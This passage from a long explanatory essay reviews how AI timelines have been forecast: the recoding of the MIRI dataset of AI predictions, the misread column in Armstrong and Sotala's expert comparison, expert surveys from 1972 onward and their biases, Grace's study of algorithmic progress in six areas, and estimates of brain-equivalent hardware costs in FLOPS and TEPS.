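| Statement made in 2010 | Armstrong's "median" | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in about 100 years" | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |
| "within 100 years" | 2060 as a range, 2110 as a deadline | 2110 | none |

Armstrong's rules can date the two statements 50 years apart, although AI Impacts pointed out that they probably mean much the same thing. Under the new coding they have the same minPY, and the blank in the last column means that the second speaker has not ruled out an earlier date.

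The new coding can also mislead. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, their minPY is 3000, though they may expect it by 2050. Someone who thinks AI likely by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 gets a minPY of 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats its minPY curve as an upper bound on the dates people had in mind. Likewise, a maxIY will often be too early, since someone who doubts AI will exist by 2050 may also doubt it will by 2065.

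The median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033, both only a few years after Armstrong's 2030, so the choice of method affects the median much less than it affects individual entries. The mean is 2067 on both measures, but AI Impacts considers the means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates dominate them. A single prediction of the year 3012, made in 2012, would add about 15 years to the mean of a list of 65 predictions.

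The caption of AI Impacts' June 2015 chart defines maxIY as the year after which AI is more likely than not and minPY as the year before which it is less likely than not, which is the wrong way round. Muehlhauser reproduced the chart with the same caption. The definitions above come from the dataset page and match its worked examples.

### Who expects AI soonest

AI Impacts also sorted the predictors into four groups by their apparent field of work: people working specifically on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. These are the results for predictions made since 2000:

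| Group | Predictions | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers understates how much their most sceptical members differ. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. The predictions were made over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had simply made theirs earlier. The figures for futurists and others are rough because each group has only six people.

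Selection bias is the obvious possible explanation for why AGI researchers expect AI so much sooner, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. AGI researchers may also know something that other researchers don't, or they may underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares the curves that each explanation would produce. Underestimating project lengths would shift all the dates earlier, selection would leave mostly the early part of the general curve, and real expertise might give a narrower band. With so few data points, these curves look much alike, and Grace thought little could be inferred.

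AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* roughly estimates that the median prediction is about two decades too early because the predictions come from populations selected for optimism. AI Impacts guesses that the median is earlier by less than another decade because optimistic statements are more likely to be published. This guess fits the project's finding that surveys of similar people gave somewhat later dates.

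A popular complaint about AI predictions, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives. If they did, older people would predict much shorter times than younger people. Someone of 30 who expects to live to 80 would say 50 years, and someone of 60 would say 20. The correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017, which is practically zero. This supports Armstrong and Sotala's rejection of the law by a different method.

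AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. The largest gap between the two distributions is about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The six predictions from before 1980 are an exception. All six put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the dataset, and the probability of that happening by chance is 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in a row. Most of the other predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether people learn from past failures.

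### The column that did not mean "expert"

On 17 May 2016 Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts had rested on a misread column. The error showed in the public spreadsheet, which had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had eight columns for how each person had reached their prediction: the outside view (comparison with similar cases), a causal model, a non-causal model, a philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, a restatement, or unclear.

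"Expert authority" applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala said they had compared. Sotala, who had done the coding, agreed that this must be what had happened.

The label seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The other 33 were therefore a mixture of experts who had given a model or an argument and non-experts who had not consulted experts. Because both groups were mixed, they could look alike even if experts and non-experts disagreed completely.

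Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared as both an "expert" and a "non-expert", because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. These repeated names made up a little over 10% of the data. Grace also noticed people who seemed to be in the wrong group, with the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter among the non-experts and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. She counted about ten obviously doubtful entries, so the column tracked expertise to some extent, but not well enough to support the finding.

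In the data, predictions from unexplained expert judgement resemble the rest. Grace thought this interesting at first sight but probably unsurprising, since Kurzweil gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends in a given interview.

She did not have time to redo the comparison with people properly classified. She had held the post back hoping to do so, which may explain why the *Accuracy* page, dated 4 June 2015, already calls the finding doubtful. Asked in the comments how she had found the mistake, she said that she didn't remember well, but guessed that she had wanted to see how the result changed after AI Impacts' deletions and had looked for a column that wasn't there.

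Sotala, in a post with the same title as Grace's, blamed a misunderstanding between himself and Armstrong about what his coding meant. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had shared the data, which let Grace catch it. He also warned against reading too much into the correction, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and research on expertise suggested that becoming good at predicting AI should be very hard.

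Armstrong replaced the faulty comparison with a new one, using AI Impacts' four groups and its minPY dates. It gives the share of each group that put AI 10 to 25 years away and the share that put it more than 75 years away:

| Group | 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
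| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, in which case the 13% in the "others" row is one person.

The tendency is weaker than Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012, however. They found 36% of predictions within a ten-year window, while the new figure of 36% is for a fifteen-year window. Half of the outsiders thought AI was more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no category of predictor stands out.

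Sotala's defence is partly right. The table supports his point about disagreement, because AI researchers divide almost evenly between near and very distant dates. The failed predictions support him less, because most are old and the oldest were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts also interpreted the disagreement differently, reasoning that many of the dates must be wrong if they differ by a century, but that the distribution as a whole may still be informative.

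AI Impacts added a correction to its June 2015 post, and Muehlhauser cut the claim from a passage he had quoted from it. But the 2014 article and the abstract of the Armstrong and Sotala paper, as Springer reprinted it in 2015, both repeat the finding that AI experts predict no differently from amateurs, which came from the misread column.

### How many independent opinions

Many of the 65 people knew or influenced one another, a problem that recoding cannot fix. In the May 2016 update to his report on timelines, Muehlhauser wrote that about 70% of the individual predictions come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed about AI risk in 2011 and 2012. The dataset therefore holds far fewer than 65 independent judgements, and its median partly depends on whom Kruel chose to write to.

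Judging by eye from AI Impacts' chart, he also thought the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. One would expect this if people were choosing a comfortable distance into the future rather than working out a date. Grace found only a little reasoning when she searched the sources, and guessed that most of the predictions were closer to gut reactions than to careful models.

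Kruel's interviews let people explain their answers, and the explanations differed. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, took the question to be when machines would do around 80% of human jobs as well as people do. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, without necessarily having the same abilities. AI Impacts noted that people would have misread at least one of them in a short questionnaire.

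## Earlier surveys of experts

Most of the people in the MIRI dataset had chosen to predict AI in public, but a survey can reach people who would never have published a prediction. AI Impacts collected surveys before it edited the individual predictions. It published its list, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), on 10 January, the day after its blog opened. The list covers twelve surveys from 1972 onwards and gives the question wording, a description of the respondents and the results. AI Impacts also wrote summaries of individual surveys.

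Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, conceded that the forecasts were very likely inaccurate and biased. But she thought they would have to be very bad to be worth ignoring, since there was so little other evidence. She also hoped that a full list would help people who knew only of the surveys that suited their views.

By June 2015 AI Impacts had put the surveys and the individual predictions on one chart. The sample sizes on the list and the 65 individual predictions add up to about 1,300, but 888 of those come from one informal online poll, and the total without it is a little over 400. Bruce Klein, a futurist, ran the poll in 2007 and asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. About half of the respondents gave dates before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes them as "friends" of an unspecified kind.

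Seven groups gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, or something close to it. These are the medians:

| Group | People | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
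| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Every 10% date except FHI's 2028 has now passed without a machine that can do most human jobs. This is consistent with the surveys, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

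### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the oldest survey on the list in *Nature* in 1973, more than thirty years before the next one. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Little else is known about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie may not have run the poll himself.

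Respondents chose one of five timescales for human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 29% expected human-level AI within twenty years, 31% chose fifty years and 40% chose longer.

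*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) contrasted Michie's survey with the popular belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. The median answer was fifty years, compared with thirty to forty in almost all later surveys. Michie's respondents might have been unusual, but they far outnumbered other early predictors. As of January 2015, the MIRI dataset had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Grace accepted that researchers may have been very optimistic in the first years of the field, but argued that they seem to have moved quickly to something like modern views, rather than saying "twenty years" every year after the Dartmouth conference.

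The poll supports Grace on the 1970s, with two reservations. Someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50 years, and Grace thought that many of them might have rounded up. The respondents also had sixteen years after Dartmouth to lower their hopes, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers believed in 1960.

When Grace wrote, nearly three-quarters of the answers could still have turned out right. The fifty-year date, 2022, has since passed, so only the 40% who chose "more than fifty" years can still be right.

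### Conference polls and interviews

The first surveys on the list to ask for probabilities were conducted at meetings of people with a strong interest in AGI. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for researchers trying to build general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), their paper on the survey, reports that all but four were doing AI research.

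Participants in the AGI-09 survey estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school exam, passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human ability altogether. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Nobel-quality science. AI Impacts used the Turing test as its stand-in for human-level AI, which is a doubtful choice. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that some participants may have been thinking of a machine that can hold an ordinary conversation, which is much less than one that can do whatever a person can do in writing.

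The participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine doing science would not have to fake human irrationality. Another suggested that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without having a child's intelligence, roughly as language models later did.

In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants at FHI's Winter Intelligence conference and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. They defined a human-level machine as one that could replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median date by which respondents gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing was 2050. A quarter of the respondents said 2040 or earlier, a quarter said 2080 or later,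 and two thought it would never happen.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) told readers to take its results "with a large grain of salt" because the respondents were a small, self-selected sample, and some had come in groups whose members probably shared views. The respondents gave IBM's Watson a median 64.5% chance of beating the human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it did within a month.

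Alexander Kruel asked 37 people for the year by which AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. His interviews also supplied many of the entries in the MIRI dataset. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* bases its medians on those who gave full sets of numbers. The median 50% date, 2035, is the earliest in the table. Kruel's definition may partly explain this, since a machine could meet it without being able to do other human work, such as nursing a patient or running a meeting.

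### Müller and Bostrom

Müller and Bostrom wanted something broader. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups to fill in a short online form:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised;
- people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers;
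- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, a group they called TOP100.

The survey received 170 responses, a response rate of 31%. The number of people who responded is slightly lower, because the total counts anyone who belonged to two groups twice.

They defined HLMI by the professions it could carry out, and avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they had found that people resisted it. They first asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what building it would involve. Cognitive science came top with 48%, ahead of neural networks with 40%. Neural networks have since produced most of the progress in AI, so the respondents' expertise was a limited guide to how the field would develop. They then asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major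 disruption. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

The combined median for a 50% chance was 2040, the figure people usually quote. The AGI conference group strongly influenced this result, since it supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050.

These averages exclude answers of "never." There were only seven such answers for the 50% date, which hardly matters, but 28 for the 90% date. Counting them would make the combined 90% date later than the published 2075.

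TOP100 is the most interesting group because its members did not have to attend an event or know the organisers to be included. Its median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives different dates for TOP100: 2022, 2040 and 2075. These are the figures for all four groups combined, apparently copied into the wrong row. The main list of surveys has the same mistake. The error makes the most-cited researchers look as optimistic as the people at the AGI conferences, although their 50% date was ten years later. Muehlhauser gave the correct figures in 2015.

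Only 29 of the 100 replied. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the idea confused would not reply, and Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. So they chose 17 people at random from the TOP100 authors who had not replied and pressed them personally by email. Two answered, and both gave a 50% date for HLMI 25 years earlier than the group's median. They also pressed 11 people from the philosophy conference, and the one who answered gave a date 55 years later than that group's median.

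Müller and Bostrom cautiously concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But they could hardly have found any, because 25 of the 28 people they pressed still did not respond, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would have been among the least likely to do so.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

With the TOP100 row corrected, the 50% dates in the table all fall between 2035 and 2050, a narrow range given that individuals' answers differ by centuries. Grace thought this agreement was probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. She also counted it as slight evidence of accuracy, because surveys that gave very different dates would have to be inaccurate.

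Some of the agreement also comes from asking similar people. The two AGI polls, the FHI poll and about half of Kruel's interviews drew on people who worked on AGI or cared enough about it to travel to a conference. Muehlhauser suspected that many experts were also influenced by the well-known dates Kurzweil and Moravec had published, which were based on computer hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson got a very different result when he informally asked about ten AI experts what percentage of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Around half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, and only one of the six people who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. At 10% every twenty years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years.

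AI Impacts thought Hanson's method had merit, since researchers know more about the recent past of their own specialty than about the future of the whole field. But it relies on steady progress and on people being able to judge what 10% of the way to human ability looks like. In June 2015 Grace listed the conflict between Hanson's result and the others among the things she most wanted to explain. AI Impacts later asked similar questions in its own 2016 survey and, at a glance, did not find such long timelines.

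### Selection bias

Published dates can come out too early even if everyone is honest. Suppose a thousand students have equally good information about AI, but some expect it in thirty years and others in three hundred. Those who expect it in thirty are more likely to make it their career. A survey of the field twenty years later will reach mostly them, so its median date will be earlier than that of the original thousand.

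The bias should be strongest among AGI researchers, who also know most about the problem. AI Impacts likewise expected AI researchers to be more biased and better informed than everyone else. No group is both expert and neutral, so any survey of experts will have some bias.

The size of the effect is hard to measure, but two comparisons give some indication of it. In Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers gave a median date of 2031, and other AI researchers gave 2062. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the gap between the AGI conference group and TOP100 was only ten years. Those two groups disagreed far more about what would follow HLMI. The AGI group gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of it, while TOP100 gave 50%.

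Published predictions are also biased because someone who expects human-level AI by 2040 is probably more likely to write about it than someone who expects it in a few centuries. A survey removes much of this bias by collecting dates from people who had no plans to publish one, but it doesn't correct for bias in who entered the field.

### Surveys against public statements

This difference suggested a test. If publication favours early dates, people who answer surveys should give later dates than similar people who make public statements. AI Impacts matched seven sets of survey results with the nearest groups in the MIRI dataset and compared the medians, using minPY for the statements:

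| Survey and its main respondents | Survey median | Median of similar public statements | How the survey compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge (people outside AI, or "other") | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |
| Kruel's interviews (AI researchers) | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| AGI-09 (AGI researchers) | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Kruel's interviews (AGI researchers) | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
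| AI@50 (AI researchers and others) | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | within the range |
| FHI's 2011 poll (AGI researchers and others) | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | within the range |
| Klein's poll (futurists and others) | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | within the range |

William Bainbridge's 2005 survey covered 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology and related fields, few of whom worked on AI. AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates about a decade later than statements by similar people, and called this a ballpark estimate.

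The comparison is very rough. Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data, so the two rows for Kruel partly compare people with themselves. The date of 2056 for AI@50 is the earliest possible reading of "more than 50 years", and since 82% of the participants chose that or "never", the true median may be much later. The largest difference, Bainbridge's 23 years, depends on a date of 2062 for "other" predictors. Elsewhere on the same page, AI Impacts gives the median for "other" predictors since 2000 as 2101, which would put Bainbridge's group 16 years earlier than the public statements instead of 23 years later. AI Impacts does not explain the discrepancy.

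However, because a minPY is an upper bound, the real gap may be wider than the table shows. The results are consistent with a modest publication bias, but the estimate of a decade is based on a few comparisons.

### What a better survey would need

In his 2015 report on timelines, Muehlhauser found three faults in the existing surveys. In some, such as Bainbridge's, most participants were not AI scientists. In others, such as the one at AGI-09, they were mainly AGI researchers or enthusiasts. The rest had no objective rule for choosing participants, who were either attendees of AI@50 or people Hanson happened to ask. Muehlhauser thought only TOP100 avoided all three faults. The survey of the Greek association arguably does too, since the association admits only published AI researchers, but just 10% of its members replied.

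He proposed repeating the TOP100 survey every three years, or perhaps every five, with a serious effort to raise the response rate and possibly a longer list of the 300 most-cited authors. At the 2013 response rate, 300 invitations would produce about 87 answers instead of 29. Müller and Bostrom had also suggested repeating their exact questionnaire to see how opinion changed.

Muehlhauser also wanted a Delphi study, in which panel members answer, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. He would have filled the panel with people from groups like FHI and MIRI, who had thought about timelines for years, and AI scientists who had given very different dates in the survey. The study was meant to reveal why they disagreed, which a form asking for three dates could not do. When he had persuaded someone in conversation to change part of their argument, they had rarely changed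 their overall date.

Choosing respondents from a citation list addresses bias in how the organisers select people, but not bias in who becomes an AI scientist. It also favours older researchers, as Müller and Bostrom noted of TOP100. A larger sample would not help if respondents were picturing different machines. Müller and Bostrom regretted not defining "most" professions, which could mean most of the occupations on a list or the occupations that most people work in. In June 2015, Grace put this problem first among her open questions, asking what experts believed once someone had checked fairly thoroughly that they were all talking about the same thing.

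AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, using a stricter definition of HLMI, and later repeated the survey. The repeats show why Muehlhauser wanted a series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 answers collected in 2023. The 2022 survey had given 2060. The forecast moved thirteen years earlier in about one year, and surveys five years apart could not have shown when the change happened.

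## Measured trends in algorithms and the price of hardware

Besides working on surveys of researchers' expectations, Grace tried to measure past trends, first in algorithms, for the study that MIRI commissioned in 2013, and then in computer hardware, for a series of AI Impacts pages from 2015.

### Six areas of algorithms research

An algorithm is the procedure a program follows, and algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which MIRI released on 2 August 2013, examines how fast such progress happens in areas where it is easy to measure.

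Grace was mainly interested in what happens after human-level AI arrives. Once the most intelligent minds are programs, they can become smarter as fast as someone, possibly another program, can improve their algorithms. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. MIRI thought Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had made the study possible. The results are also relevant to when human-level AI will arrive, because forecasts based on hardware prices omit improvements in algorithms.

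Programs get faster partly because computers do, so Grace had to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. The cleanest way is to run old and new programs on the same machine. Where nobody had done that, she estimated the improvement that faster hardware alone would have produced and subtracted it from the total.

The best data of the first kind came from competitions in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. Grace compared the fastest times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The organisers used the same computers in 2007 and 2009 and a slightly different model in 2011. On average, a problem took 35% less time two years later, or 19% less per year. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only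 9% on those that had taken less than a second. For randomly generated problems, the average improvement was 12% a year on the easier ones and 29% on the harder ones. Her summary gives 5–15% a year for SAT as a whole, lower than most of these averages, and she does not explain the difference.

For chess, Grace estimated the contribution of better algorithms by subtracting the gains due to faster hardware from total progress. The best programs had gained around 50 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. A rule of thumb among chess programmers was that each doubling of processor speed added 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware supplies about 30 of the 50 points. Grace called the estimates "very noisy", and one by Levy and Newborn implied that hardware accounted for all progress between 1978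 and 1989. She thought this implausible, partly because the best program of 2006 was rated about 200 points below a later version of itself on equivalent hardware.

The table gives her results, with chess and Go, which she counted as one domain, on separate rows:

| Area | Rate of progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year | nearly all, since the hardware barely changed |
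| Chess | 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | one stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | speed doubled every year | all, on fixed modern hardware |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | not separated |

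(A stone is the unit of handicap in Go. Mixed integer programming is a way of solving planning problems in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send.)

Grace found that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the total improvement. She does not show how she combined the areas, which differ a good deal. Mixed integer programming improved faster than hardware usually does. Nobody could tell how much of the progress in factoring came from algorithms, because the computing time people spent on factoring records had grown ten-thousandfold.

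She also warned that some of her sources had hand-picked their examples. The physics figures come from a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation. According to the report, algorithms sped up one type of simulation ten-million-fold between 1970 and 1995, while faster computers sped it up a thousandfold. The researcher João Marques-Silva chose a set of SAT problems to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a far larger speedup than any in the competition averages. Grace trusted competitions more because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Even in competitions, she expected easily measured abilities to improve faster than the ones people care about.

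She described the study as "a collection of first glances", and others have since studied algorithmic progress more thoroughly. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, and listed her work on SAT and factoring among earlier studies of particular algorithms. They complained that many claims about the pace of progress relied on poor data or narrow problems.

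The machine learning results looked discouraging in 2013, and they have become the most outdated part of the study. The accuracy of programs that parse sentences had risen from about 90% in 1992 to 93% in 2008, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that software for language and vision usually stopped improving well below human ability. But Grace also quoted an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about an image recognition contest in October 2012. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%, which LeCun called the recent "defining moment" in computer vision. On its page about the study, AI Impacts notes that it has not updated the findings since 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster by 2017.

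### Epoch AI's later estimates

Epoch AI has measured progress in machine learning in a way that Grace could not. In 2024 it estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard was falling about threefold a year. In December 2025 it put the yearly gain at about sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50. That range includes both no progress (a factor of 1) and the earlier estimate, so the change from three to six is little evidence that progress sped up.

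These figures are much higher than Grace's 5–15% a year for SAT, but they measure something different. Epoch AI measures how much less computation is needed over time to reach the same result. Grace's machine learning data mostly track how scores on a fixed test changed, whatever computer the researchers used. The same progress can look fast on one measure and slow on the other. Grace made this point about translation, where a gain of one percentage point is arguably worth much more at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

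The fields also differ in how much effort goes into them. Individuals, pairs of programmers or university teams wrote most of the Go programs in Grace's study, while large companies now train language models. Faster progress in language models could therefore reflect more researchers rather than an easier field. Grace wanted to measure the effort behind each improvement but found it generally harder to measure than the results.

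### From a brain to a price

AI Impacts' hardware pages use a method that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made popular. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does.
2. Multiply this by the price of that much computing.
3. Extrapolate the falling price until the machine costs no more than a person, which AI Impacts took to be $100 an hour.

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, explained why it matters when enough hardware for human-level AI becomes affordable. If the brain relies on simple algorithms, human-level AI might arrive soon after that date, but if it relies on complicated, undiscovered ones, having enough hardware might be almost irrelevant. Most possibilities lie in between, and across the whole range Grace thought human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive around the time the hardware became affordable.

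Most earlier estimates of the brain's computing power were in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), a measure of arithmetic speed. They are hard to make because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its calculations. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed measuring communication instead, in TEPS (traversed edges per second). Large computers often use more resources to move information than to do arithmetic, and the brain may too. Communication is also easier to count, since neurons send most of their long-distance messages as electrical spikes.

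On the TEPS benchmark, a computer searches a very large random network, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't take the test, but it is a network of neurons joined by synapses. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts one spike crossing one synapse as one link:

180–320 trillion synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 18–640 trillion TEPS

AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* bases its price on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It spreads the machine's $250 million price over five years, which comes to $5,704 an hour, and adds $395 an hour for cheap electricity. Sequoia scored 23,751 billion TEPS, so a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour. At that rate, matching a brain, estimated at 18,000 to 640,000 billion TEPS, would cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

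AI Impacts assumed that the price falls tenfold every four years. The wait in years is therefore

4 × log₁₀(hourly cost ÷ $100)

The estimated cost is 47 to 1,700 times the wage, which gives a wait of 6.7 to 12.9 years. Counted from 2015, this means the cost of matching a brain in TEPS would fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2028.

Under the formula, a tenfold error in AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's performance moves the date by only four years, and a hundredfold error moves it by eight. The date is 2032 instead of 2028 if the brain performs 6,400 trillion TEPS, and 2018 instead of 2022 if it performs 1.8 trillion.

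The $0.26 price was uncertain. Mira, a similar supercomputer, came to $0.09, but AI Impacts distrusted the price it had for Mira, which had been projected in advance. The other three machines came to between $0.30 and $1.13 after an adjustment for the parts not used in the test. AI Impacts also checked a third-generation iPad, which came to $0.26.

The rate at which the price of TEPS falls is less certain. The benchmark had existed only since 2010, and early scores had risen more than a thousandfold in two years, probably because people were still learning to use it. AI Impacts therefore used the trend in FLOPS prices, because the top machines all achieved 1 to 2 billion TEPS per trillion FLOPS. This weakens one of the method's advantages, since its TEPS estimate of the brain is fairly independent of earlier estimates but its projected date relies on the same price trend they used.

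### Other brain estimates

A month before the TEPS estimate, Grace had applied AI Impacts' hardware prices to three older estimates of the brain. She put the price of one FLOPS at about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour, again falling tenfold every four years:

| Brain estimate | Size | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ FLOPS | $1,000 | 2019 |
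| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOPS | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state of cells | 10²² FLOPS | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ FLOPS | $1 trillion | 2055 |
| AI Impacts | 18–640 trillion TEPS | $4,700–$170,000 | 2022–2028 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures come from their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in software. The two FHI researchers estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail, and Grace used the three that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. These rows therefore differ mostly in how much biology a simulation has to include. An AI that does the same work as a brain without copying it might need much less computing.

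The date in Moravec's row had already passed when Grace wrote. She pointed out that if his estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution", so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Moravec had expected suitable computers in the 2020s, because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. Grace expected someone to build such a machine by the time that much computing cost $1 million.

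AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* shows how much the uncertainty depends on the measure. Measured in FLOPS, hardware equivalent to a brain cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour in 2015. That range spans more than eleven orders of magnitude, or about 46 years of falling prices at the assumed rate. In TEPS, the range is a factor of 36, or about six years. The TEPS range is narrower partly because AI Impacts settled some hard questions by assumption, including whether signals inside a neuron matter and whether a spike carries more information than a computer sends along one link. AI Impacts later said that the TEPS range did not represent its uncertainty about the method.

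Storing the contents of a brain would have cost only $300 to $3,000 in total. The hourly costs can't simply be added, because someone who pays for TEPS also gets FLOPS from the same machine.

### Objections to the method

In the April 2016 revision of his report on timelines, Muehlhauser gave forecasts of this kind "very little weight". He mentioned the TEPS estimate in a footnote.

One of his objections was that nobody knows how much computation the brain does, since the estimates he had seen differed by many orders of magnitude. Under the formula, each factor of ten adds only four years, so the objection is less damaging than it sounds. It is more damaging if prices fall slowly.

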